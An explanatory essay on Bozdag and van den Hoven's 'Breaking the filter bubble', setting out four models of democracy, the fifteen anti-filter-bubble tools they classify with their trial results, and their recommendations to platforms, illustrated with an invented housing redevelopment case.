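# Bozdag and van den Hoven's "Breaking the filter bubble: democracy and design"

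## Four models of democracy and the harm each sees in a filter bubble

Bozdag and van den Hoven's *Breaking the filter bubble* (2015), published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, is about how personalized search engines and news feeds affect democracy and how software designers can respond. Engin Bozdag, a computer scientist, wrote it with his doctoral supervisor, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, while studying at Delft University of Technology. Nearly the same text is a chapter of Bozdag's thesis, *Bursting the Filter Bubble* (2015).

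The political activist Eli Pariser made the term "filter bubble" famous with his 2011 book of that name. In an interview with The Marginalian (*The Filter Bubble*, 2011), he described the bubble as a "personal universe of information" that the filters of Facebook, Google and Yahoo construct for each user. These filters are recommender systems, which pick and rank a few items for each user from a large pool. They use the user's past clicks, preferences and contacts to predict what the user will click next, and they put those items first. The new clicks shape the next predictions, and items with low scores drop out of sight. Pariser told a WNYC Studios radio programme (*The Filter Bubble*) about two people who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One got news of the spill and the other got stock tips.

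The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already warned about people filtering information for themselves. Online, they can read and talk to only people who agree with them, and such groups drift toward more extreme positions. In the thesis, "filter bubble" refers to both kinds of narrowing. Researchers disagree about how common either is.

The thesis follows Value Sensitive Design, a method for building human values into technology through three kinds of study. In conceptual studies, researchers clarify what a value means and where it conflicts with others. In empirical studies, they observe, interview or measure the people concerned. In technical studies, they examine how a system's features help or hinder the value, and how to build it in. The work on democracy is conceptual and technical.

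Critics of Value Sensitive Design had complained that it supplies no ethical theory and so no way to settle conflicts between values. Bozdag and van den Hoven look for a theory in political philosophy and find several rival ones. Democracy is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people who agree it is valuable keep disagreeing, with good reasons on each side, about what it requires. Bozdag and van den Hoven therefore describe four models of democracy, the norms each sets for the flow of information, and which of those norms a filter bubble violates. They later sort 15 tools by the same scheme.

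An invented case shows how much the four models' answers differ. A city council proposes to demolish and rebuild a district of rented flats. The plan is on the council's website, the local newspaper has reported it, and a tenants' group has posted objections. One resident of the district gets her news from a social media feed. For years she has clicked on football and recipes, and nothing about the plan appears in her feed. She hears of it only after the council has voted.

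### The liberal model

In the liberal model, democracy protects individual freedom and counts individual preferences. Jeremy Bentham argued that people in power will serve their own interests unless voters regularly have the chance to remove them. John Stuart Mill also feared that the majority could oppress people as thoroughly as a king. Citizens need to know their options and choose among them freely, but they do not need to debate with one another.

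The norms that Bozdag and van den Hoven draw from this are awareness of the available preferences, self-determination, autonomy, free media and respect for human dignity. They also list "adaptive preferences", which is puzzling because these are preferences that people adjust to fit the options they have. Presumably they mean it as something to guard against.

Under this norm, a filter does harm when it is hidden, because people can't choose an option they don't know exists or object to a filter they don't know is there. The thesis cites a 2015 study in which most of the Facebook users did not know that an algorithm filtered their feed, and were very upset to learn that it had left out posts by close friends and family. Another complaint concerns the power of a company that both sells the advertising and selects the information. The media are then no longer free in the liberal sense, because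 the selection can serve the advertiser.

A liberal, then, objects that someone else's software filtered local planning out of the resident's feed without telling her. The remedy is to tell her that the feed is filtered, show her what it leaves out and give her control over the filter. If she then switches local politics off, a liberal of this kind has no further complaint, even though the resident will know as little about the plan as before.

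Van den Hoven had earlier defended a more demanding liberal view. In 2008, he and Emma Rooksby argued that information is what John Rawls called a primary good, something useful to people whatever they want from life. On this view, liberty is worth less to someone who cannot find the information she needs, even if the platform is open about its filters.

The paper is less consistent about whether liberals should care about diversity of opinion. It says that this is not a liberal concern and treats Mill as an exception, yet it also calls viewpoint diversity important to almost all models of democracy. "Almost all" allows for one model that does without it, but Mill is hard to set aside. Ferree and colleagues (2002), in *Four models of public sphere*, trace the liberal theory of representative government back to him, and the thesis itself opens with his argument against silencing an opinion.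 If the opinion is right, Mill wrote, people lose the chance to exchange error for truth. If it is wrong, they lose the "clearer perception and livelier impression of truth" that comes from its collision with error. This argument gives people a reason to encounter opposing opinions, beyond a right to look them up.

Adaptive preferences support the same conclusion. After ten years of football in her feed, the resident may sincerely say that planning bores her. If the feed helped form that taste, a settings menu alone would not make her choice free. She would first have to come across some local politics.

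Both statements can be true if "liberal" is read narrowly. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, describes an "aggregative" model that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, in which parties compete for votes and citizens periodically accept or reject their leaders. Voters in that system need a range of options to choose from, but they don't have to take in the arguments for each. The paper's remark about liberals fits this model well, but it is a poor description of Mill's view.

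### The deliberative model

Deliberative democrats think counting preferences is not enough. They consider a decision legitimate when it comes out of reasoned discussion among free and equal citizens. Mouffe, who opposes the idea, describes its two main schools. In Rawls's version, citizens reason in public within a framework of basic liberal principles, which people would reach if they set aside their own interests. Jürgen Habermas emphasizes procedure. He thinks everyone should have the same chance to open a debate and to question its agenda and the rules of discussion, and that the better argument should prevail. Joshua Cohen, a follower of Rawls, calls a decision collective only if it emerges from arrangements that let equals reason together in public. Both schools distinguish a rational consensus from a mere compromise between interests.

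Deliberative democracy has the longest list of norms in the paper. Citizens should discover facts, perspectives and disagreements, work out their common interests, refine their arguments and respect one another's opinions. They should take part as free and equal people, reason rather than bargain, and aim for consensus. They should also develop a collective spirit and build their identities through self-discovery.

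In this model, a filter bubble does harm by shrinking the pool of ideas. People who see only what they already agree with do not find out that others disagree, so nothing forces them to improve their reasons, and they gradually lose respect for the other side. Bozdag and van den Hoven add the loss of an "informational commons", a stock of shared information that a public can draw on. A reader who knowingly builds her own bubble does the same damage, so Sunstein's worry belongs in this model, while Pariser's hidden filter troubles liberals first. Pariser makes both complaints in his May 2011 newspaper article, excerpted in Who Built America?'s *The Filter Bubble*. He asks companies to let users adjust their own filters and says that democracy depends on citizens' ability to engage with multiple viewpoints.

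In the redevelopment case, a deliberative democrat would regret the poor quality of the debate as well as the resident's ignorance of the plan. The resident never weighed the council's reasons against the tenants', and neither side had to respond to her reasons, so the vote is less legitimate than it might have been. Notifying her of the plan would not be enough to fix this, because she also needs the best arguments on each side, from people she would not normally read, and a place to reply to them before the vote.

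The paper lists eight objections to deliberation. Four concern the participants: articulate and confident people dominate, many citizens know little about politics, many care only about their own interests, and many hold unexamined beliefs, which majority rule then amplifies. The next two are that discussion becomes messy when many people take part and that most people don't have time to master the issues. The seventh is Sunstein's point that like-minded people polarize when they talk to each other, while social pressure keeps the few who know better quiet. The eighth is that requiring people to argue from shared premises or appeal to the common good stops dissenters from speaking on their own terms.

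These objections have conflicting implications for the design of a news feed. Polarization among like-minded people is a reason to include opposing views. But readers lack time, which is a reason to keep filtering, since each opposing article takes up some of their limited attention. And if articulate people dominate discussion, a feed that adds "the other side" may mostly add more articulate people.

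### The contestatory model

The contestatory model focuses more on power than on consensus or individual choice. It draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory, in which people are free to the extent that nobody has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their affairs. A tenant whose landlord could evict her on a whim is unfree in this sense, even if he never does it.

It follows that a government need not always do what people want, but people must always be able to challenge what it does. Pettit wants procedures that bring out the relevant considerations wherever officials make decisions, whether in parliament, the administration or the courts. He also wants citizens to be able to object when those considerations did not in fact decide the outcome. Even a small minority must be able to object in a way that is liable to change the result. Bozdag and van den Hoven write that contestability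 here takes the place usually given to consent. This slightly overstates Pettit's position, since his *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002) defends a democracy with both elections and contestation.

This model has three norms: freedom from domination, awareness of who the oppressors are, and the ability to contest matters effectively. On an online platform, these norms require two channels. One must bring citizens news of developments they might want to oppose, along with the facts that would justify opposing them. The other must carry their objections to a large public and to the people who make the decision.

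Neither channel is much use alone. A resident who learns of the plan but cannot make herself heard knows only that others have power over her home, and a large audience does not help her contest a plan she hasn't heard about. A filter can close both channels at once, because the ranking that hid the plan from her will also determine whether her neighbours see her protest. Bozdag and van den Hoven point out that not every Facebook post reaches its author's followers, and that a website with key information may never get near the top of Google's results.

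In the redevelopment case, the council wronged the resident by using its power over her home when she could not challenge it. This would be wrong even if the plan were excellent and she would have voted for it. She needed an alert while the period for objections was still open, and a way to get her objection to both her neighbours and the council. Viewpoint diversity in itself does little to provide either. One dated notice would help her more than ten well-balanced opinion pieces about housing policy. Personalization, though blamed for filter bubbles, could even deliver that notice. "Breaking the filter bubble" notes that a platform can use what it knows about a user to highlight an event of particular importance to that user, while human editors put the most important events in front of everyone.

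The republican model overlaps with the others. White (2014), in *Republicanism*, suggests that republican ideas of democracy may offer a way to combine or balance the deliberative and agonistic models. Pettit's citizens need reasons, as deliberative democrats would wish, but they are also always ready for a fight. The republican test is still distinct, because a good discussion would fail it if the resident had no means of affecting the outcome.

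### The agonistic model

In addition to the liberal, deliberative and contestatory models, Bozdag and van den Hoven describe a fourth, which some summaries of the paper omit. They call it agonism, or inclusive political communication, give it its own heading and norms, and base it on the ideas of Mouffe and Iris Marion Young.

Mouffe holds that no procedure can remove conflict from politics or produce a rational consensus that includes everyone. Liberty and equality, for example, conflict, and there is no neutral way to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Any apparent consensus is one side's victory and hides the people who lost. Democratic politics must therefore turn antagonism, in which opponents are enemies to destroy, into agonism, in which they are adversaries. Adversaries fight each other's ideas hard but never question each other's right to defend them. In Electra's *Agonistic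 Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe still keeps the category of enemy for those who reject the basis of pluralist democracy.

Young starts from inequality between social groups. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*, she argues that powerful groups can often define the "common good" to suit their own experience and priorities, so asking people to put their differences aside favours the powerful. Under such conditions, treating every individual alike does not make a discussion inclusive. Institutions have to include disadvantaged groups explicitly, and those groups may need disorderly or annoying protest to be heard at all.

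The paper condenses this into four norms: conflict rather than consensus, passions rather than rationality, struggle rather than agreement, and inclusion. It then describes two harms. The more convincing one is that filters that favour what a user already agrees with will seldom pick up minority voices. To reach a large public, minorities must then buy advertisements or game the algorithm, which takes money or technical skill.

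The other harm is that adversaries become enemies, because opponents who never meet cannot learn to tolerate each other. This argument is weaker, because meeting can also make enemies. The thesis cites a study of Canadian Twitter users in which 40% of the messages between ideologically distant parties were hostile or negative. In *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, Sax (2022) wants news recommenders to take agonism seriously, but warns that a lot of provocative content could produce antagonism. Breaking a bubble serves this model only if the people who meet outside it are willing to treat one another as legitimate opponents.

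An agonist would focus on the tenants' group rather than the one resident. The group's posts circulated among people who already agreed, and nobody elsewhere challenged the council's description of the scheme as a benefit to the whole city. An agonist would show the tenants' case to people who would not have chosen to read it, in the tenants' own words, including the angry ones. The disagreement should also stay visible after the vote, so that people don't mistake the council's majority for general agreement.

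Young may not belong in the same group as Mouffe. Young rejects the demand that citizens put their differences aside, but she does so to improve public discussion. She argues that people in different social positions know different things, and that by sharing what they know they can judge more objectively what justice requires. Mouffe does not have this aim. A feed based on Young's principles would include minority voices to correct the majority's blind spots, and many deliberative democrats could accept it.

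The contrast between Mouffe and the deliberative democrats is also less sharp than the paper's list of opposites suggests. Sax cites the media theorist Lincoln Dahlberg, who argued in 2005 that Mouffe reads Habermas too narrowly. On a more generous reading, Habermas leaves considerable room for contestation and for styles of speech that are not strictly rational. If Dahlberg is right, the phrase "passions rather than rationality" contrasts Mouffe's view with an oversimplified version of Habermas's.

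Dahlberg (2013) later limited his own defence in *Exclusions of the Public Sphere Conception*. He grants that deliberative theorists have done much more about exclusion than their critics allow. They treat their norms as revisable and have written at length about protest, emotion and the "counter-publics" that excluded groups form for themselves. But he finds that this does not answer the core criticism. Deliberative theorists still derive the standard of legitimate speech from theory, outside politics, and still subordinate emotional speech to reasoned argument. He notes that his own 2005 paper had imposed a similar restriction. Deliberative theorists and their critics can therefore both admit the tenants' anger to the feed, but they disagree over whether the rule that admits it is itself open to political challenge.

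## The fifteen tools and what their trials found

Bozdag and van den Hoven searched for tools against filter bubbles between January and June 2014 and listed 15 tools and studies. They went through the academic papers that cited a 2010 study by Sean Munson and Paul Resnick, one of the first to design and test such a tool. They also followed human–computer interaction researchers on Twitter, noting the tools that came up, and searched Google with keywords including "filter bubble", "design" and "selective exposure", psychologists' term for people's tendency to seek information that agrees with them.

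This method probably favoured tools that expose people to opposing opinions. Munson and Resnick tested how people react to news lists that mix agreeable and challenging items, so most papers that cite them will be about such exposure. The makers of a petition website, or of a service that alerts residents to planning applications, would have no reason to cite that study or to describe their work as a cure for filter bubbles. The search could also miss unpublished changes that platforms made to their own rankings.

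The table that sorts the tools by model of democracy has only ten entries, four liberal and six deliberative. The text adds Reflect, Hypothes.is, Munson and Resnick's own study, and the work of Liao and Fu, all deliberative. That makes 14 tools, or 15 if you count Liao and Fu's two papers separately.

### Tools that show people their own bubble

The four liberal tools show users what they read, or what a filter keeps from them. Bozdag and van den Hoven report a trial for only one of the four, Balancer. This Chrome extension recorded visits to a fixed list of news sites, each with a score between −1 (conservative) and 1 (liberal). It averaged the scores for the week and displayed the result as a stick figure on a tightrope. When a user's reading leaned far to one side, the figure looked about to fall, and the extension recommended neutral or opposing sites.

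Munson, Lee and Resnick (2013), in *Encouraging Reading of Diverse Political Viewpoints with a Browser Widget*, compared users who got this feedback immediately with a control group who waited 28 days for it. Among people whose reading leaned left, those with feedback moved slightly further toward the centre. For a typical user, who made about 187 visits to listed sites every four weeks, the difference was about four extra visits a month to a strongly conservative site such as Fox News, or 20 to a fairly neutral one such as ABC News. The much smaller group whose reading leaned right moved a long way toward liberal sites with or without the feedback, and the difference was not significant. The paper's abstract gives the overall effect as one to two extra visits a week to opposing sites, but the higher figure comes from the group whose reading leaned right.

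Bozdag and van den Hoven report that most Balancer users hardly changed their reading, while a few changed it a lot. All of them had chosen to install a tool to balance what they read, so the effect on other people might well be smaller. An average is also a crude measure of diversity, because someone who reads the far left and the far right in equal amounts gets the same score as someone who reads only ABC News. Balancer could not help someone like the resident in the redevelopment case, who has no political reading to balance.

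Scoopinion, another browser add-on, recorded which news sites people visited and what types of story they read. It drew a "media fingerprint" in which the outlets they used most had the largest circles. It also recommended stories that matched the user's habits, so a reader who followed them could end up with a narrower range than before.

Bobble addressed the platform's filter rather than the user's habits. When someone searched Google, Bobble sent the same query to more than 40 other computers around the world. It marked in yellow the results only that user had received, and in red those only others had received. The user could follow the missing links, but Bobble did not change Google's filter. Some of the differences presumably came from the computers' locations rather than anyone's past clicks.

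Nagulendra and Vassileva's visualization gave users the most control. They built it for a peer-to-peer social network, and it showed which friends and topics were inside a user's bubble and which were outside. Users could keep their bubble as it was or change the filter by editing the picture to add or remove a friend for a particular topic.

### Tools that bring in other views

The deliberative tools try to get people to read, weigh or discuss opinions they do not share. The largest trial involved 179,195 people who had searched for news on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Bozdag and van den Hoven report that 81% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats clicked on items from one of the most polarized outlets on their own side, while 4% and 6% clicked on such outlets on the other side. The researchers then paired searches that the two sides phrase differently, such as "obamacare" and "affordable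 health care". They showed some of the users who typed either phrase a mix of results from both sides, without telling them. Clicks on opposing outlets did not go up.

Yom-Tov, Dumais and Guo had more success when they chose opposing pages whose wording was close to the user's own. Reading then moved 25% toward the centre. In *Promoting Civil Discourse Through Search Engine Diversity*, they also report that users clicked 38% more on opposing pages with above-average similarity to their own language than on those below average. People who saw more diverse results went on reading more diverse results and became more interested in news overall. A page that uses a reader's own vocabulary may also be closer to that reader's opinions, in which case part of the gain came from showing people milder opposition. The study's stated goal was better civil discourse, but clicks do not measure whether people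 argued more civilly afterwards.

Travis Kriplean and others at the University of Washington built ConsiderIt for Washington State's 2010 election, when voters had to decide on nine ballot measures, including a new income tax on high earners. For each measure, users set a slider between strong support and strong opposition, then listed pros and cons, writing their own points or adding other people's. A second slider then let them revise their position. A results page divided users into seven groups by position. Clicking on a group showed the points its members had found most important, so a supporter of the tax could see which of its benefits the strongest opponents conceded.

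The ranking of points favored arguments that appealed to more than one side. For each of the seven groups *s*, let α*ₛ* be the share of its members who added a point to their list after seeing it. Dividing each α*ₛ* by their sum gives the proportions *pₛ*, and the point's "diverse appeal" is the entropy of these proportions, −Σ *pₛ* log₇ *pₛ*. The score is 1 if all seven groups adopted the point at the same rate, about 0.36 if only two groups adopted it and did so at the same rate, and 0 if only one group adopted it. Because a point that hardly anyone adopts could still score 1, the ranking gave equal weight to two other quantities, the share of all viewers who adopted the point and the number of people who did.

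Kriplean, Morgan and colleagues, in *Supporting Reflective Public Thought with ConsiderIt*, counted 8,813 visitors in the weeks before the election, of whom 468 registered and took a position. Of the 678 lists with at least one point, 41.4% included both a pro and a con. In 599 lists, users who had taken a side borrowed points from others who had also taken one, and 33.7% of these lists included a point by someone on the opposite side. ConsiderIt showed authors' names beside their points but not their political affiliations, which may have made borrowing easier. The trial had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many people would have weighed both sides without the tool.

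Bozdag and van den Hoven mix up two studies when they write that in "a small survey of 7 users", 46.3% had changed their stance on at least one measure. No whole number of people out of seven gives that percentage. According to the original paper, seven people took part in a laboratory session, while the percentage comes from a survey that 21.6% of 250 willing users completed. That is 54 people, and 25 of 54 is 46.3%. The breakdown also fits a total of 25, with 14 people saying they had switched sides, eight that they had moderated their views and three that they had strengthened them.

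The corrected result is still weak evidence of open-mindedness. On two of the most polarized measures, every survey respondent whom the researchers could match to a position took the liberal side, compared with 36% of voters in the election. The system's records also differ from what people remembered. Where users moved the slider both before and after making their list, 47.4% shifted by at least one group, but most of those shifts strengthened the original position and only 13.3% crossed to the other side. But among the few people who came back on another day to revise a position, more than half switched sides. Perhaps they had more time to think, or people who change their minds are more likely to come back.

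OpinionSpace showed each comment in a discussion as a dot on a two-dimensional map, placed according to the commenter's answers to a short questionnaire about values. Readers could look for comments far from their own position and rate how much they agreed with each comment and how much they respected it. A dot grew when people whose values differed from the commenter's rated the comment highly. The separate respect rating is useful to deliberative democrats, who want people to take an argument seriously even when it doesn't persuade them.

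Reflect put a box beside every online comment and invited readers to restate, in up to 140 characters, what the commenter had said. Readers then had to mark the sentences they were restating, and the commenter could confirm or correct the restatement. In *Is This What You Meant?*, Kriplean, Toomim and colleagues tried it on four stories at Slashdot, a technology news site with a reputation for harsh discussion. There, 247 people wrote 734 restatements, about one for every comment. More than half of the restatements came from people who had not commented on the stories.

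Of the 734 restatements, 69.0% conveyed the meaning of the comment, but only 23.7% did so without adding anything. The rest of these drew out an implication, put the comment in context or mocked it. The remaining 31% were insults, replies, irrelevant remarks or mere repetition. Readers could vote to hide bad restatements, and of the 555 left visible, 442 (almost 80%) conveyed the comment's meaning. Both the original paper and Bozdag and van den Hoven call this 80% neutral, but by the original paper's counts, roughly 60 of the 442 were mocking or hostile. The trial shows that people will use a box designed for listening, and mostly as intended. It did not test whether commenters felt better understood or treated each other with more respect.

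Rbutr, an add-on for Chrome, notified readers when someone had disputed the page they were on. It relied on users to find rebuttals and link them to the articles they disputed. It could show a counterargument to someone who would never have searched for one, but only if that person had installed it. Bozdag and van den Hoven report no trial of it.

"Breaking the filter bubble" describes the remaining work briefly. NewsCube grouped articles about an event by the aspects they emphasized, and in a laboratory test its users read more stories and explored more aspects than people using Google News. Political Blend was a mobile app that matched people with different political views and encouraged them to discuss politics over coffee. Hypothes.is let readers highlight and comment on individual sentences of a web page. Liao and Fu studied how a sense of threat, involvement in a topic, and labels for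 a source's expertise and position affected what people chose to read. Munson and Resnick varied the proportion of agreeable and challenging news in a list and found that some people preferred only agreeable items while others preferred a mix.

### Inferring a designer's idea of democracy

Bozdag and van den Hoven sort the tools on the assumption that designers' values show up in what they make. This assumption is central to Value Sensitive Design, but that method also includes interviews with the people concerned. Bozdag and van den Hoven did not interview any of the designers and relied on the tools' features and published descriptions.

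In their work on ConsiderIt, Kriplean and colleagues discuss three ideals of public communication: deliberation, individual self-expression and solidarity within a group. They choose deliberation and say they want to accommodate the other two without undermining it.

Balancer is harder to classify. Bozdag and van den Hoven call it liberal because its main purpose is to make users aware of their own bias, though they grant that it might improve the quality of people's information in the long run. However, Munson and colleagues begin their case for diverse reading with the deliberative democrats Habermas and Cohen. Munson also told PBS that exposure to diverse political content is important for reaching consensus on controversial issues. In *Bursting Your (Filter) Bubble*, Resnick, Garrett and colleagues (2013) presented Balancer, ConsiderIt, Reflect and OpinionSpace as ways to promote deliberation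 and exposure to diverse views.

Balancer's design also supports the deliberative interpretation. A plain chart would have given users the facts about their reading, but Munson and colleagues chose the tightrope walker to convey what people *should* do. Suppose a user sees from the figure that she reads only liberal sites and decides to carry on. By the liberal standard, Balancer has worked because her choice is now informed, but in the trial she would have counted as unaffected.

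Rbutr has the opposite problem. It is in the deliberative group, but it mainly makes readers aware of another option, a rebuttal they are free to ignore. Bozdag and van den Hoven accept that one design can serve several models, but their table cannot show this. Moving either tool would not fill the gap they find, since neither belongs in the contestatory or agonistic group.

### Newer trials of search results and feeds

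The trials of the 15 tools are now mostly of historical interest, although Kriplean still maintains ConsiderIt, which cities, cohousing communities and academic reviewers have used, according to its project page. Researchers have since returned to the choice between prompting readers, as Balancer did, and changing the results, as Bing did. Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran studies on health, finance, social issues and politics for *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, using Google, ChatGPT, an AI-powered version of Bing and their own search tools. They found that people search in ways that reflect their existing beliefs, and that systems optimized for relevance then return equally narrow answers. Changing the algorithm countered this more effectively than interventions aimed at users.

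The trial measured whether people update their beliefs, which is closest to the deliberative norm of discovering facts and improving one's reasons. The result is awkward for liberals, because the approach that lets users decide entirely for themselves what to search for was less effective.

Software can also now classify individual posts. In 2012, Munson and colleagues had to score whole websites because they could not classify each article fast enough to give useful feedback. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a large language model to identify posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party. They reordered each participant's feed as it loaded, so that some people saw more of these posts and others saw fewer. The preregistered experiment ran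 for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants who had agreed to install a browser extension.

The researchers mainly measured how warmly people felt toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100. According to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, people who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer on average, and those who saw more became about two points cooler. The effect is small, but the researchers produced it in ten days without removing any posts. Because they set the ranking themselves, the trial shows how a feed's order can affect people's feelings but doesn't measure the effect of X's own algorithm.

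Warmth toward the other party is related to the deliberative norm of respect for other people's opinions and to the agonistic concern that adversaries should not become enemies. It differs from both, since people can dislike a party and still defend its right to speak. It also doesn't measure viewpoint diversity, since a feed could be free of hostility and contain only one party's opinions. The trial didn't address the liberal norm of awareness either. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said that users basically could not notice the reordering.

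The result is partly encouraging for an agonist because it suggests that how opponents appear in a feed affects whether people come to see them as enemies. But Piccardi and colleagues moved antidemocratic posts and partisan hostility up or down together, whereas Mouffe would treat a post that rejects democracy very differently from an angry attack on a party's policies. If the tenants in the redevelopment case blamed the council's ruling party angrily enough, this kind of ranking could push their posts down too.

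## Designing for contestation and minority voices

The main finding of *Breaking the filter bubble* is that none of the 15 tools serves the contestatory or agonistic model. Users of OpinionSpace or ConsiderIt may come across a dissenting voice, but Bozdag and van den Hoven expect such voices to get lost among the items that most people like. ConsiderIt's ranking could have this effect because it rewarded points with broad appeal.

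In 1983, the media scholars McQuail and van Cuilenburg argued that media should reflect opinions in proportion to how many people hold them and give all people and ideas equal access. A proportional selection would do both if every opinion had the same number of supporters, but opinions usually cluster around the mainstream, so it leaves minorities little room. Bozdag and van den Hoven consider this undesirable because social change usually begins with minority views.

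Bozdag and van den Hoven suggest that the gap may exist because designers have not come across the missing models, or because they know them and prefer others. They have no evidence for either explanation and propose interviewing the designers. ConsiderIt's makers compared several ideals of communication before choosing deliberation, but did not include the contestatory and agonistic models. Bias in Bozdag and van den Hoven's search for tools may also explain part of the gap.

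In the conclusion of the thesis, Bozdag leans toward the first explanation. He writes that experience of online environments does not by itself teach designers that democracy is a contested concept. His advice that designers should learn about other models also depends on this explanation, because a designer who already knows the agonistic model and rejects it would gain little from hearing about it again.

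Mülksüzleştirme, Turkish for "dispossession", is the closest thing to an agonistic tool that Bozdag and van den Hoven describe. Its contributors pool data on urban redevelopment in Turkey and draw interactive maps of the partnerships between the government and private developers. One map shows that a corporation with many government projects also owns major news organisations, including the Turkish version of CNN.

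Bozdag and van den Hoven call such projects agonistic because they reveal hegemony, the dominance of one group over others. Mülksüzleştirme fits the contestatory model at least as well, since that model requires people to know who has power over them. A similar map could show the tenants in the redevelopment case whether the developer owns the newspaper praising the council's plan. But the project does not change anyone's feed, and few people know that it exists. Readers also cannot use a map to object to what they find.

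### Political alerts and the objections to them

Bozdag and van den Hoven make seven recommendations to the companies that run feeds and search engines. They describe each in a sentence or two, without a detailed design, but the redevelopment case suggests what each would change.

Three of the recommendations serve the contestatory model. The first, on publicity, is that a platform should show important information about people in power even when its algorithm would normally leave it out. The resident would then see the council's plan, and its record on earlier schemes, alongside posts about football and recipes. The second, on alerts, is that the platform should notify people of politically important events as well as commercial ones. The resident might get a message that the period for objections ends on Friday. The third, on effective contestation, is that key information should reach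 the other people who could use it. If a tenant posted evidence that the council had exaggerated the cost of repairs, the platform would show the post to everyone in the district.

This still falls short of Pettit's requirement that an objection be able to change the outcome. A feed cannot oblige the council to answer the tenants, even though it can gather a large audience for them.

Liberals may object that the platform is overriding the resident's choices for her own good. Bozdag and van den Hoven accept that such designs can reduce autonomy and lead people to question the platform's honesty. They answer that the platform should state its goal openly and support it with theory and public deliberation. Letting the resident turn the notices off would satisfy a liberal of the narrow kind, but people who never click on politics are probably the most likely to turn them off. Leaving the notices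 on by default, with a label that explains them, would be a reasonable compromise, though some of the people who most need them would still turn them off.

Facebook objected for a different reason. A manager of its News Feed said the company must not decide that specific information deserves promotion, and called doing so a "very, very slippery slope". Bozdag and van den Hoven reply that Facebook is already an important source of news. In one American study, 48% of 10,000 people said they had seen news about politics and government there in the past week. This shows Facebook has influence, but not that the company should use that influence to choose political stories.

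The thesis's chapter on online experiments contains a better reply. In a 2010 experiment with 61 million users, Facebook put messages encouraging people to vote at the top of their feeds. The results suggest this raised turnout by close to 340,000 votes. Facebook had therefore already decided that one political message deserved promotion. But the experiment also makes the slippery slope more plausible, because a company that can persuade people to vote might be able to persuade them to vote for a particular candidate.

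### Reaching people who do not want to listen

Two more recommendations serve the agonistic model. The first is to give minorities and marginalized groups special attention so that they reach a larger audience. The platform would show the tenants' posts to people elsewhere in the city, even those whose past clicks predicted no interest. The second is to let users choose among real alternatives, not only the dominant views. A search for the plan would return the tenants' own scheme for repairing the flats as well as the main parties' positions.

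A platform could follow one of these recommendations but fail at the other. Witschge (2008), in *Examining Online Public Discourse in Context*, compared a month of Dutch debate about honour killings in newspapers and on web forums. The forums covered more positions and possible solutions, but showed little sign that people of immigrant descent took part. Native Dutch users seemed to dominate even on a Moroccan-Dutch forum. The newspapers gave more space to women and people of immigrant descent, though most people they quoted or published belonged to the political elite. A search page could likewise show many opinions about tenants when hardly any of them come from tenants.

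Citing Witschge's research, Bozdag and van den Hoven warn that even when minorities get to speak, majorities usually ignore their views. Witschge (2011) describes one case in detail in *From confrontation to understanding*. In January 2004, a 17-year-old student of Turkish descent shot and killed his teacher at a Dutch school. Five days later Ertan, a Dutch Muslim blogger, wrote a column called "Murat, I love you", in which he blamed Dutch society for the killing. The column appeared on three forums and drew 139 reactions.

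None of them discussed what Ertan had written. Forty-six of the posts were personal attacks. Only eight statements dealt with the killing or its causes, and just three of those came with supporting arguments. Witschge concludes that Ertan had formal access to the debate but no meaningful access.

It is hard to predict from the reaction to Ertan's column how people would respond to tenants who object to losing their homes, because his case is so extreme. The column glorified a killing, and in 2006 a court sentenced him to community service for inciting hatred and violence against homosexuals and for insulting and threatening a minister. By Mouffe's standard, he may not have been a legitimate adversary, though the people who responded with abuse about Muslims were not treating him as one either.

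Witschge also found a more encouraging discussion, with strong alternative voices and a few participants who tried to understand them. These participants greeted the people they disagreed with, told stories and shared personal experiences, and the discussion produced some understanding. This supports Young's view that public discussion should allow more than formal argument.

Bozdag and van den Hoven anticipate part of the problem in their recommendations. They want designers to make sure that people actually consider opposing views, because simply displaying them can lead to abuse. Designers could add a box like Reflect's to a feed and have readers restate the tenants' complaint before replying. But this is a deliberative remedy, and the sample already included tools that offered it. It could even work against the agonistic model if a polite restatement removed the anger that the tenants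 wanted people to hear.

A larger audience can also harm the minority. Bozdag notes in the thesis that harassment often follows when minority users' tweets spread widely, and calls for more research and for experiments with different ways of presenting minority views. Until there is a way that works, a platform should at least ask minority users before it shows their posts to people who may be hostile.

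### Making the filter's choices visible

The remaining recommendation is to show users that every selection is a contest between contrary perspectives. Bozdag and van den Hoven take this from a 2013 paper by the media researcher Kate Crawford. In the published version, *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?* (2016), Crawford argues that algorithms pick clear "winners" from contests over information, while users see little of how those contests work.

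In her example from Reddit, users tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers from photographs after the 2013 attack. Hundreds voted for the theory that one suspect was Sunil Tripathi, a missing student, and it rose to the top. Within an hour mainstream media were naming him, but he had nothing to do with the attack. The ranking made it look as if everyone on Reddit agreed, but in the surviving comments people dispute the resemblance and call the search a witch hunt. A note beside the top post that many users rejected the theory would have made the disagreement visible. On a search page about the council's plan, a similar note could label the top article as supporting the plan and link to others that oppose it.

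Crawford thinks the contest also takes place outside the algorithm. For example, publishers and reviewers try to outwit Amazon's rankings, and Amazon changes the rankings in response. A list of the items that lost would therefore show only part of the contest over what people see.

In the thesis, Bozdag goes further and asks platforms to publish the goals of their filters. He doubts that publishing the source code would help, because most users could not understand it and even experts would struggle to predict the results from it. Employees also remove or demote items by hand. He wants platforms to explain those decisions too, and to publish a list of them.

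He also wants feeds to explain individual selections. A user might see a note that the feed is showing 150 of 1,050 possible items to reduce information overload, or that it has included an article from the other side to increase diversity. The feed could also show people how many others had seen their posts. This last figure might be the most useful to the tenants, who could tell whether their neighbours had ignored their protest or had never received it.

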